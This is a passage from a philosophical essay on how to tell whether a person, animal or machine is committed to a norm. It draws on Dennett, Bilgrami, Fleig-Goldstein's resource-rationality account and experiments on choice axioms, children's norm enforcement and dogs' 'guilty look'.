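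Haugeland gives little argument for that verdict, and it fits badly with what he says about John Searle in the same interview. Searle imagined answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook written in English. He would not understand any Chinese, and he concluded that a computer running the same rules would not either. Haugeland replies that people had hoped the whole system would understand Chinese, not the processor, whose part Searle was playing. The same reply applies to refusing. The processor can't refuse an instruction, but that doesn't show that the whole system can't, since people disobey orders even though their nerve cells can't refuse to fire.

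Caring whether one gets things right does distinguish the woman from a heart, but Haugeland has not shown that a causal system couldn't care. A machine might give a damn if that consists in noticing conflicts, checking again, and changing one's mind or conduct. If Haugeland means something more, he needs to say what it is.

### Dennett on prediction

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work from its physical make-up, from what it is designed to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. With a chess program, working from its physical make-up is far too slow. But if we assume that it wants to win and sees that its queen is in danger, we will expect it to move the queen, and we will often be right. Dennett thought that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably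 and extensively in this third way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

Dennett also doubted that any facts about function settle exactly what a state means. He imagined a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. It also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight, and in America this is a mistake. If someone ships the machine to Panama to collect the local coins, accepting them is no longer a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought the same is true of our own inner states, with natural selection in the place of the machine's owners.

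Dennett held that the patterns we use to make these predictions are real. His view therefore differs from Descartes's idea of a label in the observer's mind, though the two may sound alike. Someone who could calculate the path of every particle in the woman's body but knew nothing of beliefs would miss what her refusals at different weddings have in common.

If we extend his view to commitments, the woman has a commitment because assuming she has one lets us predict what she does. The test is stricter than it sounds. If we treat the dog as committed to leaving the food alone, our predictions succeed while the family is at the table but may well fail once they have left. We predict better by assuming that the dog wants the food and expects a scolding. We gain nothing by attributing commitments to the thermostat once we know how its switch works.

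Haugeland could object that we can predict the chess program equally well whether or not it cares about chess. Dennett can answer that if caring never affects what something would do, it is unclear why our account should include it. If caring does affect what something would do, a good enough prediction will include that difference.

Dennett's answer is persuasive, but it depends heavily on which behaviour we try to predict. An interpreter predicts the program's next move by working out what it would be rational to do, and the program may meet that standard without holding itself to it. To find out whether something holds itself to a standard, we have to predict what it does when it falls short, and also what it does outside ordinary conditions. At most dinners, we could predict what the man who hates the taste of meat will do by supposing that he shares the woman's principles. But if the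 host serves soya that tastes exactly like lamb, and tells everyone so, she will eat it and he will refuse it.

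## How psychologists could detect a commitment

An observer at the next wedding could not tell from what the guests eat who has a norm against eating meat. The woman turns down the lamb, and so does the man who hates the taste. A cousin who likes lamb but is afraid of what her vegetarian mother-in-law would say also turns it down, as does a teenager whose friends have all asked for the lentils.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes two tendencies that could explain the teenager's behavior. People are inclined to do what most others around them do, and to model themselves on people of high status. These tendencies may lead the teenager to hold the norm himself or only to pick up a habit, and his plate would look the same either way.

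Researchers can partly exclude fear by having people act anonymously. In some experiments, strangers play a cooperation game with each other only once. The encyclopedia reports that they routinely cooperate even when they have been told they are anonymous. Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation of this, but habit is a good one. Someone who has spent her life cooperating with people she will meet again may do the same in a laboratory without thinking about it.

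Asking people what they are committed to is not a reliable test. If her mother-in-law is listening, the cousin may insincerely say that killing animals is wrong. Other people are sincere but mistaken, like someone who says she is committed to getting up at six and then finds that she doesn't care. Effort is not a reliable sign either. The woman needs self-control to keep her norm when she is hungry, but the encyclopedia also cites research suggesting that people may need self-control to *break* a norm they have internalized, such as keeping promises.

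If Bilgrami is right that commitment requires a readiness to accept criticism and do better, the most useful evidence should come from what people do after they fail to live up to a commitment. Psychologists and economists have found several ways to collect such evidence, mostly in studies of other questions.

### Showing people their own breach

In May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais had lunch with the American statistician Leonard Savage at a conference in Paris, and asked him to choose between some imaginary gambles. Savage had just presented a theory of rational choice, and his answers broke one of its axioms. He later set out the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

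| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage, like many people, preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gamble 1 makes them rich for certain, whereas Gambles 3 and 4 will probably leave them with nothing, so they may as well try for the larger prize. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles, so they are no reason to prefer either one. On the remaining tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Someone who prefers 1 to 2 should therefore prefer 3 to 4, which is an instance of what Savage called the sure-thing principle.

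Savage changed his mind about the second pair and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original answers. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs the reasoning behind the change. Savage behaved much as the woman did on the morning after the wedding. He held a standard, broke it, saw the breach as his own mistake and brought his choice back into line. However, the axiom was his own and he had a book to write about it, so he may also have had a personal motive for keeping to it.

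In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave a similar pair of choices to 29 people with less at stake. Those who broke the axiom then read an argument for it, those who obeyed it read an argument against it, and everyone chose again. Breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. The sample was small, and because the gambles were imaginary, nobody lost anything by choosing carelessly. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite a later experiment that replicated the result.

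If the people who kept breaking the axiom understood the argument, they were probably not committed to it. They may have been committed to a rival norm, such as Allais's view that giving certainty extra weight is reasonable. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that Savage's kind of theory may be the wrong standard for people who break the axiom on purpose. Slovic and Tversky's design can't distinguish people with a rival norm from people with none, because participants didn't have to say beforehand which norm they accepted.

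Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, added that step. Their experiment had three stages:

1. Participants saw a series of rules for choosing between lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make the choice themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the experimenters had picked because people tend to break the rules there.
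3. They saw each case in which they had broken a rule they had adopted, with the rule and their choices side by side. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Six of the rules were axioms from the theory of rational choice. One of these, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a diner who picks the soup from a menu of soup, salad and lentils to still pick the soup when the lentils run out. Any decision in the experiment could determine what a participant earned, so adopting a rule was more than saying that one agreed with it.

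The 110 participants were mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University. On average, about 85% adopted each axiom, but adopting an axiom made no detectable difference to whether they obeyed it. Participants broke axioms they had adopted 30% of the time and axioms they had not adopted 24% of the time. If a commitment were just a disposition to do what it requires, these figures would suggest that hardly anyone was committed to the axioms. But when participants saw that they had broken an axiom they had adopted, they changed their choices to fit it in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in only 13%. In 37%, they left the conflict as it was.

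To check whether participants just liked following rules or wanted to please the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about one participant in ten adopted each of these. According to a reanalysis by Bayle and colleagues, participants who resolved a conflict between a choice and a rule they had adopted did so by changing the choice 79% of the time when the rule was an axiom, but only 36% of the time when it was an axiom's opposite.

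The reanalysis also found that this difference came mainly from two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the axiom closest to Savage's, the original researchers' online experiment had found no difference. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. This suggests that some apparent corrections come from a wish to match what one said a few minutes earlier, which would be at most a commitment to consistency. Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives and found the original pattern again, though with smaller effects.

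The results for the other axioms are hard to interpret. In the laboratory, participants broke an opposite rule they had adopted in only 124 cases across six rules, so a comparison for a single axiom could easily miss a real difference. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise breaches of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, we couldn't tell whether they were committed to those axioms, because they can't respond to a failure they don't recognise.

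The participants who wanted to keep both the rule and the choice that broke it are the most puzzling. They seem to lack the readiness to do better. But Dietrich and colleagues discuss a point of Broome's that may help explain them. A person can believe that rationality requires something without knowing how to reason her way to it. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may see that she must give up one preference without seeing which. Savage found a way of looking at the gambles that showed him what to change. Still, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could see what the rule would have chosen, so this difficulty alone can explain few of these cases.

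People who haven't adopted any rule beforehand also tend to become more consistent. Benjamin and his co-authors showed 596 Cornell students where their choices about imaginary retirement investments conflicted with one another. When the students reconsidered, their choices on average fitted almost all the axioms better. But showing people a conflict can suggest that they ought to remove it, and these students had given no sign of accepting the axioms beforehand.

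None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether they did better next time, as the woman did when she asked about the menu before the next wedding. To test for a similar change, experimenters could give participants new lotteries a week later, without reminding them of the rules, and see whether those who had corrected themselves now broke the axioms less often.

### Does understanding bring acceptance?

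Slovic and Tversky also considered what psychologists now call the understanding/acceptance principle, which holds that the better someone understands a valid norm, the more inclined she will be to accept it. Keith Stanovich and Richard West later used the principle in reverse, suggesting that if people who think harder or reason better tend to conform to a norm, this is some evidence that the norm is the right one.

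Savage's change of mind fits the principle, but one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's findings doesn't fit it well. Online participants who did worse on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. The economists consider this only suggestive. Perhaps the more reflective participants had already thought about their choices and meant them.

The psychologists Elqayam and Evans, in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, object to supporting norms with evidence about what people do. They discuss a famous puzzle in which four cards show A, G, 3 and 7. Participants must turn over only the cards needed to test the rule that every card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The standard answer is A and 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would refute the rule. Only about 10% of people give that answer. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that the more popular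 choices are rational if people are looking for the most informative cards. We can't learn whether people *should* follow logic or look for information by collecting more data on which cards they turn over.

This objection is strong against anyone trying to show that Savage's axiom is valid. A psychologist who only wants to know whether someone is *committed* to the axiom can avoid the objection, because people can be committed to bad norms. But the psychologist still needs to know which norm the person accepts, and the card puzzle shows how easily a researcher can get this wrong. Someone who turns over A and 3, and isn't troubled when she hears the standard answer, may not have broken any norm she accepts.

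### Asking people what they ought to do

A questionnaire can at least distinguish what people think they ought to do from what they expect to do. In *You Should Really Think This Through*, Oktar and Lombrozo used one to study when people think they should trust their gut and when they think they should think things over. They asked each of 654 American adults about one of twelve kinds of decision, such as choosing a partner, a pet or an investment.

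In the story about romance, you meet Alex and Taylor at a café and feel that only Alex would suit you. You then work with a relationship counsellor to list what matters to you, and Alex turns out to be a 35% match and Taylor a 65% match. Participants said whom they would choose and whom they should choose. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they rely on intuition in such decisions and how much one *ought* to.

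Averaged over the twelve kinds of decision, people said they relied on intuition more than one ought to (4.69 versus 4.25) and deliberated less than one ought to (4.68 versus 5.03). The gaps are small, but they suggest that people weren't just reporting their habits as norms.

People who believed more strongly that one ought to rely on intuition were also more likely to say they would make the intuitive choice, even after controlling for what they said they usually do. But the association was small. Each extra point on the "ought" scale went with a shift of 0.08 points on the five-point choice scale, compared with 0.34 points for each extra point on the scale for what people usually do. Beliefs about how much one ought to deliberate had no detectable additional association with choice.

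Oktar and Lombrozo call these views "normative commitments". In a further experiment with 1,002 people, they asked some what a character should do and others which option was better for her, and the answers differed. So people's "should" judgments weren't just predictions about which choice would turn out well. But someone can think she ought to do something without being committed to it, like the smoker who accepts that she ought to stop.

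The cousin's motive could also influence the answers. In another of their experiments, 555 people judged characters who had followed either their gut or their analysis. Following one's gut seemed especially authentic in largely the same kinds of decision where people had said one ought to follow it, with a correlation of 0.85 across only twelve data points. Oktar and Lombrozo take this to suggest that people endorse intuition partly because of what it shows about the person choosing, to herself or to others. Someone could sincerely accept a norm for that reason, or she could just know that choosing a boyfriend by analysis looks bad.

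Many participants expected to choose differently from how they thought they should, but nobody asked whether this bothered them, which is the question that matters most for commitment.

### Correcting a puppet

Children too young for a questionnaire can still object when somebody does something wrong. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello relied on this in *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), two studies of two- and three-year-olds. An adult taught each child simple new games. In one, called "daxing", players pushed a block across a board with a stick. A puppet then asked to join in and did something else, such as tipping the board so that the block slid down.

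In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement but wasn't playing the game, so it made no mistake. Both age groups protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when the movement was a mistake. The three-year-olds did so more explicitly, sometimes telling the puppet that this was not how the game went.

The movement was the same in both conditions, so the children can't have objected just because they disliked it. They probably didn't object out of fear either, since the puppet was at fault and they had no reason to expect trouble. They may have been surprised, because they had learned to expect pushing whenever someone announced a game of daxing. But surprise doesn't explain why a child would tell the puppet how to play.

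Protest is better evidence that a child recognises a norm than that she is committed to it. Plenty of adults enforce norms they don't apply to themselves. A man who lectures other guests about eating the lamb, then eats a burger on the way home without a second thought, has no commitment to avoiding meat. Brandom would probably give the children's protests more weight, because he thinks norms depend on people assessing one another. On Bilgrami's view, the children's reactions when they notice that they have tipped the board themselves would matter more.

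### Breaking off a game

In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009), Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues studied what children do when a partner breaks a joint commitment and when they break one themselves. In the first study, an adult played with a child and suddenly stopped. In one condition, they had agreed to play together. In the other, the adult had joined in with what the child was already doing. The 24 three-year-olds tried to bring her back, or waited for her to start again, more often when there had been an agreement. The 24 two-year-olds made no such distinction.

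Their second study comes closer to the woman's case because the children did the leaving. The experimenters tempted 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds away from a game they were playing with an adult. Children who had agreed to play were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her the toy. This suggests that the agreement still mattered to them as they broke it. But they may instead have learned that adults get annoyed when someone walks out on an agreement, and acknowledged leaving to prevent that.

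Raphaela Heesen and colleagues tried something similar with apes. In *Bonobos Engage in Joint Commitment* (2020), they interrupted captive bonobos, for instance while one was grooming another. The bonobos usually resumed what they had been doing, and they were more likely to resume a social activity than a solitary one. In *Assessing Joint Commitment as a Process in Great Apes* (2021), the researchers examined 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive bonobos and chimpanzees. Both species frequently exchanged looks and signals before they began and before they parted, somewhat like people saying hello and goodbye.

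These results make it harder to claim that only humans manage joint activities in this way, but they don't show that a bonobo thinks it owes its partner anything. It may go back because it enjoys being groomed more than playing alone. The experiment with children handles this objection better, because the researchers could vary whether there had been an agreement while keeping the game much the same, and nobody has an equally simple way to make an agreement with a bonobo.

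All these experiments also concern commitments *to* someone. The castaway who resolves not to eat the island's goats makes a commitment too, but has no partner who could be left waiting.

### The guilty look

Many dog owners think they have seen a dog respond to her own breach. They come home to an overturned bin, and the dog lowers her head and won't look at them. The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this impression on 14 dogs in *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"* (2009).

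Each owner told their dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. The owner didn't always hear the truth about whether the dog had eaten it, so owners scolded some obedient dogs and gave some disobedient dogs a friendly greeting. Horowitz then compared how often the dogs showed the behaviours that owners associate with guilt.

Dogs that had eaten the treat showed no more of the guilty look than dogs that hadn't. Dogs showed more of it when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a greater effect on those that had done nothing wrong. Horowitz concluded that the look is a response to the owner's behaviour and doesn't show that the dog understands it has misbehaved.

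With only 14 dogs, the study could have missed a small effect of disobedience. It also tests just one sign of guilt, so a dog might feel guilty without showing it this way. But the result removes the evidence most owners rely on. It also fits the earlier finding that dogs take less forbidden food while someone is watching, since in both cases the dog's behaviour depends on the person in the room.

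Horowitz varied whether her dogs broke a rule separately from whether they were criticized, so she could tell which of the two they were responding to. The experiments with people didn't separate them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected themselves only after someone had shown them a breach, so we don't know how much they were responding to the breach itself and how much to having it pointed out. The woman's guilt on the morning after the wedding is easier to interpret because nobody had scolded her.

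### Do norms need rules in the head?

There is a dispute behind these experiments about what psychologists may infer from behaviour that maintains a norm. Many researchers think humans have evolved mechanisms that store rules and motivate people to obey and enforce them. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes rejects this in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024). She defines normativity by three kinds of behaviour: compliance, enforcement and commentary, which means talking about what people may or must do. She thinks part of this behaviour comes from general learning processes that we share with many animals, and the rest from explicit thinking about rules, which she says children acquire from the people around them rather than inherit genetically.

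Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews go further in *A Pluralistic Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2022). They start from patterns of conformity that a community maintains, and doubt that any one kind of mechanism explains them all. The same norm might depend on a remembered rule in one person and on habit in another. According to the encyclopedia, they also suggest that some norms may not be represented in anyone's mind, and may instead emerge from how people repeatedly interact.

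How close people stand when they talk could be an example. Suppose everyone in a town steps back when somebody comes within half a metre, because it feels uncomfortable. Newcomers soon learn to keep their distance. The pattern is stable, and people who depart from it meet resistance, but perhaps nobody has ever thought that standing closer is wrong.

Heyes therefore agrees with Westra and Andrews that compliance and enforcement don't prove that people have a special store of rules. They disagree more about the alternative. Heyes gives explicit thought about rules a distinctive role in human normativity, while Westra and Andrews don't want to build any particular kind of thought into the definition of a norm, which makes it easier to look for norms in animals. According to the encyclopedia, infants and animals couldn't have norms if norms had to be sentences in a language like English. It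 also describes proposals that don't require such sentences, including one in which the brain stores norms as maps of which acts bring rewards.

If Westra and Andrews are right about even a few norms, we can't infer that a person has a commitment just because her community has a norm. In the town, everyone follows and enforces the norm, but it's possible that nobody regards standing too close as a failure. Commentary is better evidence, since a person who sincerely says "I shouldn't have stood so close" does regard it as a failure. Having an inner rule isn't enough for a commitment either, because an anthropologist may know a village's rules better than the villagers do, and use them to predict what everyone will do, without accepting any of them.

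### Which method comes closest

Nielsen and Rehbeck's method comes closest to detecting what Bilgrami means by commitment. They establish that people accept a norm, find cases where they break it, and let them choose between changing their conduct and giving up the norm. The puppet study shows how children respond to someone else's failure, and the questionnaire doesn't show how anyone responds to failure. The second study of broken-off games looks at the child's own breach, but the researchers have to infer what the breach means to her from a glance or a gesture.

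Experimenters could improve the method further by borrowing from Horowitz. They could tell some participants about real breaches, accuse others of breaches they hadn't committed, and leave the rest to check their own choices. A committed person should correct a real breach, including one she finds herself, and reject a false accusation once she has checked it. Someone who only wants to avoid criticism would be more likely to accept any accusation, true or false. If a participant responded as a committed person should, and also broke the rule less often a week later without a reminder, we would have good evidence that she was committed to it.

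No version of this experiment would work on the dog, because she can't adopt a rule by ticking a box. Researchers would need a sign that she treats taking the food as a mistake even when nobody has scolded her or is about to, and the guilty look doesn't show this. The experiment is also limited with people, because it would give them roughly the same time, memory and information throughout. Fleig-Goldstein proposes changing such limits to see whether the person still does as well as the new limits allow.

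## Commitment as doing one's best when limits change

Suppose the caterers at the next wedding forget the vegetarian meals. The woman finds another way to avoid meat, filling her plate with potatoes and eating properly when she gets home. The teenager who asked for lentils because his friends did may just take the lamb.

In January 2026, Fleig-Goldstein proposed that something is committed to a goal if and only if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards that goal, which means that it continues to do as well as its limits allow when those limits change. He defines this capacity only in terms of performance, although its name suggests introspection.

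### Doing well within limits

The proposal starts from an idea in cognitive science called resource-rationality. Some ideals of reasoning are impossible for anyone to meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that an extremely fast computer would need 20 billion years to check just 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. It seems unfair to call a person irrational for not completing such a check. We can instead compare her reasoning with other methods available to someone with the same limits.

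Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use this comparison to work out how people think. They define the best method for a task as the one, among those a given brain can carry out, with the greatest expected benefit minus the expected value of the time and mental resources it uses. For example, someone who hopes to win at least $5 may accept the second of seven gambles without looking at the rest. This can be the best policy when looking takes time, though it would be careless if looking took no time or effort. She doesn't have to work this out herself, because evolution or learning may already have given her the method.

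Fleig-Goldstein defines resource-rationality as a relation between a strategy, a goal, an environment and a set of constraints. The strategy is what the system observably does, such as the moves it makes in a board game. The experimenter chooses the goal and the environment. A constraint can be any material fact about the system that limits its performance, from the number of layers in a neural network to the amount of sugar in someone's blood. It has to explain the system's mistakes, so the fact that the system makes a particular mistake isn't itself a constraint. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes the plain fact that young children can't run a mile in under four minutes from the claim that they aren't excellent runners, which already judges them by a standard.

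Lieder and Griffiths treat constraints as fixed, but they say researchers may have to redo the analysis if exhaustion or brain growth changes the constraints enough. Fleig-Goldstein asks whether the person, animal or machine would adjust to such changes on its own.

### The definition and an example

He states his definitions in words, but notation makes them easier to apply. Let C be a system's constraints, S(C) the set of strategies open to a system with those constraints, and V(s) how well strategy s achieves the goal in the given environment.

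- A system is **resource-rational** under C if it uses a strategy s in S(C) such that V(s) ≥ V(t) for every t in S(C).
- It has an **unbounded meta-reflective capacity** if, whenever its constraints change from C to some C′, it then uses a strategy that is best in S(C′).
- It has a **bounded meta-reflective capacity** if it does so after some changes but not others.

In an invented example, two systems, A and B, have to say whether a stew contains meat. They can inspect a spoonful, which takes 5 seconds and gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can also read the ingredient list, which takes 40 seconds and gives the right answer 98% of the time. We first give them 10 seconds for each stew, and then 60.

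| Time allowed | Best available accuracy | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 70% | Inspects a spoonful: 70% | Inspects a spoonful: 70% |
| 60 seconds | 98% | Inspects a spoonful: 70% | Reads the list: 98% |

With 10 seconds, both systems are resource-rational and nobody could tell them apart. With 60 seconds, A is as accurate as before but no longer resource-rational, because it doesn't use the better strategy now available to it. We could also cut the time back to 10 seconds. If B kept reading the list, it would run out of time before it had an answer, which would show that it can adapt to having more time but not less.

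Fleig-Goldstein thinks people often have a one-sided capacity of this kind. Someone who knows long multiplication can use the same method to multiply much larger numbers once she has a sheet of paper. If we take away her paper or rush her, the method may fail completely. He compares this to what the linguist Noam Chomsky calls competence, what a person could do in principle with more resources.

### Finding the limits

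We have to know what limits a system to apply the definition. Fleig-Goldstein says that a new constraint either makes the system do worse or makes it work harder to do equally well. If you usually need an hour for a test and do just as well in 45 minutes, you have adapted. Doing just as well on paper of a different colour doesn't show that you adapted, because the test didn't become harder.

Extra effort can be hard to see, since a duck that keeps the same speed may be paddling harder against a current. An observer could look for signs of strain or a change of method, check whether similar ducks slow down in the same current, or see whether this duck slows down in a stronger one.

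We can often describe a constraint from outside or from inside. Hunger, for example, can be described from outside as the condition of someone who has gone days without food and is making more mistakes, or from inside as a state of her hormones and metabolism. We need only the outside description to apply the test.

People may also change their method during a memory test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a list of eight words, including "catching", "dog", "frisbees" and "yellow", that is easier to remember as four phrases, such as "yellow dog" and "catching frisbees". If someone starts to group the words as the list grows, she has adapted in the way the definition requires.

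However, different limits can produce the same mistakes. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, compares the search for hidden limits with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but planets with various masses and positions could have caused them. Similarly, he says, a departure from ideal performance usually leaves its source "massively underdetermined". He therefore wants researchers to check that a proposed limit also improves predictions about other tasks.

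### Comparing commitments

On this view, commitments come in degrees, and we measure them by what it takes to break them. Let B(x) be the set of constraints under which x fails to do as well as possible. Then x has a stronger commitment than y if B(x) is a proper subset of B(y). That is, everything that breaks x's commitment also breaks y's, and something else breaks only y's. Consider four people who avoid meat:

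- Ann would not eat it even if she were starving.
- Ben would eat it only if he were starving.
- Cara would eat it if she were starving, or to avoid offending a host.
- Dev would eat it if he were starving, or if a restaurant had nothing else.

Ann's commitment is stronger than Ben's, and Ben's is stronger than Cara's or Dev's. But we can't rank Cara against Dev, because each has a breaking point that the other lacks. Counting breaking points wouldn't help, since Fleig-Goldstein sees no general way to weigh an offended host against a bad menu. The strength of commitments is therefore a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked.

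Most people would probably hesitate over Cara and Dev too. But one odd weakness is enough to prevent a comparison. Ann would starve for her principles, but if she would eat a sausage for a million pounds and Ben wouldn't, we can no longer say that she is more committed than he is.

Fleig-Goldstein also considers two vegans who would both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island. One thinks this would be wrong, while the other thinks the right norm makes an exception for survival. The first has a bounded commitment to strict veganism, and the second may have an unbounded commitment to veganism with a survival exception. They behave identically on the island, so it seems no behavioural test could tell them apart.

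He proposes changing something other than their food supply. We could train the first vegan's self-control, give her a drug that increases her determination, or show her documentaries that strengthen her motivation. She might then refuse the meat. He predicts that none of this would affect the second vegan, because nothing was stopping him from doing what his norm requires.

The proposal is ingenious, but the documentaries could also persuade the second vegan that survival is no excuse. He would then refuse the meat because his norm had changed, not because he was finally living up to his old one. It would be more useful to ask him whether he did wrong the last time he ate meat on the island.

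### Why the capacity is supposed to be necessary and sufficient

Fleig-Goldstein argues that the capacity is necessary because we expect it of committed people. Someone who gives up as soon as a goal becomes difficult, or ignores an easy chance to do better, has at most a weak aspiration. He adds that commitments must support plans. In Bratman's theory, an intention is a partial plan that a person keeps fairly stable and fills in over time. She must get around obstacles to keep it stable and use opportunities to fill it in.

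He argues that the capacity is sufficient because having a commitment means doing one's best whatever happens. A system with an unbounded capacity does this by persisting when the goal becomes harder and taking advantage when it becomes easier. It also tries to increase its own resources where it can, because otherwise it would do worse than systems that did. The same reasoning is supposed to cover weaker commitments, such as that of a person who recycles until it becomes too much trouble.

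The argument for necessity shows that a committed person must adapt, but not that she must adapt perfectly. A third system might use its 60 seconds to read the list badly and get 90% of the stews right. It would have improved a great deal without doing the best it could. Similarly, a committed vegetarian in a strange town may overlook the best restaurant for her. Lieder and Griffiths allow for such cases, pointing out that people also have limited resources for choosing their methods, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes think too much or too little. Fleig-Goldstein would do better to require that a system usually improves when it can.

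The argument for sufficiency has a different weakness. He says someone who doesn't recycle but would start if it were easier already has a bounded commitment to recycling. By this standard, a man who never thinks about rubbish and would recycle only if the council put a bin next to his desk is committed to recycling. It is more natural to say that the man might recycle without being committed to it.

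His account is also in tension with a claim he starts from, Bilgrami's claim that even higher-order dispositions are not enough for a commitment. A capacity to change strategy when limits change looks like such a disposition. He fairly describes it as a richer behavioural concept than the simple dispositions of traditional behaviourism, but Bilgrami's objection applies to complicated dispositions too.

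### Which failures count against someone

Fleig-Goldstein wants to explain when someone has a commitment and when we should hold her responsible. He thinks our response to a failure should depend on the limit that caused it. In his main example, a driver misses a change in the speed limit.

| Kind of limit | Why the driver missed the sign | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Excusable | Another car was passing her dangerously | She did wrong but isn't to blame, and gets no ticket |
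| Forgivable | Problems at work had overwhelmed her | She is to blame and deserves a ticket, but keeps her licence |
| Competence-undermining | She was drunk, and she does the same thing twice more | She is not competent to be on the road, and loses her licence |

He sorts limits mainly by whether the person could change them. Nobody can acquire a perfect memory, so we excuse people for occasionally forgetting. A limit is forgivable if the person can reasonably be expected to improve it, though perhaps not at once. A competence-undermining limit prevents her from improving enough. The woman's lapse at the wedding was forgivable, since she could have eaten something beforehand and drunk less.

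But the possibility of change doesn't explain the difference between excusable and competence-undermining limits, because the person can't do much about either. They seem to differ in how badly they affect the task. A driver who occasionally forgets a street name can still drive safely, while one who can't stop drinking cannot. Fleig-Goldstein seems to rely on this difference when he says we wouldn't tolerate a pocket calculator that gave a wrong answer one time in a hundred. He treats the possibility of change as only part of the basis for sorting limits, and leaves open whether the rest is moral fact or social convention.

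Fleig-Goldstein's account also implies that nobody can be both competent and beyond reform. If a man does something vile and nothing could ever lead him to do better, then on this account he lacks the relevant capacity rather than culpably refusing to use it. Society may still lock him up because he is incompetent, but not because he deserves it. Many people will find this hard to accept, since unrepentant cruelty is what they resent most. Fleig-Goldstein welcomes attempts to extend the account to cover people who are beyond reform.

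### Toasters, streams and deceivers

One of the objections Fleig-Goldstein answers is that engineers already have the concept of robustness, a system's ability to keep performing well when its surroundings vary. He replies that many variations have nothing to do with commitment. If a vegan moves from Portland to Berlin and both cities are equally easy for vegans, her continued veganism is robust but doesn't show that she has adapted to anything. Similarly, if you have promised to watch a series only with your partner, a tempting new episode tests your promise in a way that a new sofa doesn't. This is a good reply, and it explains why we learn more about the vegan's commitment from a wedding with no vegetarian meals than from ten dinners at home.

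Another objection is that the test is too easy to pass. He imagines a smart toaster that still makes toast when someone unplugs it, fetches bread from the bread box, and orders more online when the box is empty. Similarly, a stream flows round a rock and continues downhill. He accepts that the toaster is committed to making toast, and that we could even credit the stream with a very weak commitment to reaching the bottom. Such commitments don't make anything a responsible agent. He sees no sharp boundary in nature here, and thinks that what we recognise as genuine commitment is the same capacity directed at more demanding ends, such as moral or rational norms.

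If Fleig-Goldstein is right about the toaster, the thermostat probably has a commitment too, because it leaves the heating on for longer when somebody opens a window. But the thermostat was supposed to fail any good test of commitment. Fleig-Goldstein can say that its commitment is tiny, which would help if commitments differed from a thermostat's behavior only in degree. But the woman, besides having more ways of avoiding meat than the thermostat has of keeping a room warm, thinks she was wrong to eat the lamb.

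He comes closest to this problem when he discusses apologies. The objection is that a committed agent must be ready to admit failures, and meta-reflection doesn't guarantee this. He answers that a sincere apology depends on other commitments, such as honesty, and that what someone does matters more than what she says. He also claims that recognising an error as an error requires the capacity for meta-reflection.

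His definition doesn't support this last claim, because it covers only whether performance remains the best available. System B switches to the list of ingredients when it has more time, but nothing in the example suggests that it regards any of its wrong answers as failures. He could require this, but that would be Bilgrami's condition, and Fleig-Goldstein hoped to avoid assumptions about a system's mental states.

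His remaining example is a system that recycles only to seem virtuous, so that it can mislead people later. He says it still has a bounded commitment to recycling, which serves a higher commitment to deceiving people. This is consistent, but it means the test doesn't distinguish following a norm from conforming to it. The test could also mislead us about how strong a commitment is. Until we found the point where recycling stopped serving the deception, the deceiver might seem more committed to recycling than an honest person who is sometimes lazy.

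### The resourceful addict

A smoker could be as good at adapting as the toaster described by Fleig-Goldstein, a case he doesn't discuss. When her local shop closes, she drives to a petrol station. She rolls her own cigarettes when she is short of money and buys in bulk when she gets a pay rise. When her office bans smoking, she goes out a back door to smoke. So she has a bounded meta-reflective capacity towards smoking, even though she thinks she ought to stop.

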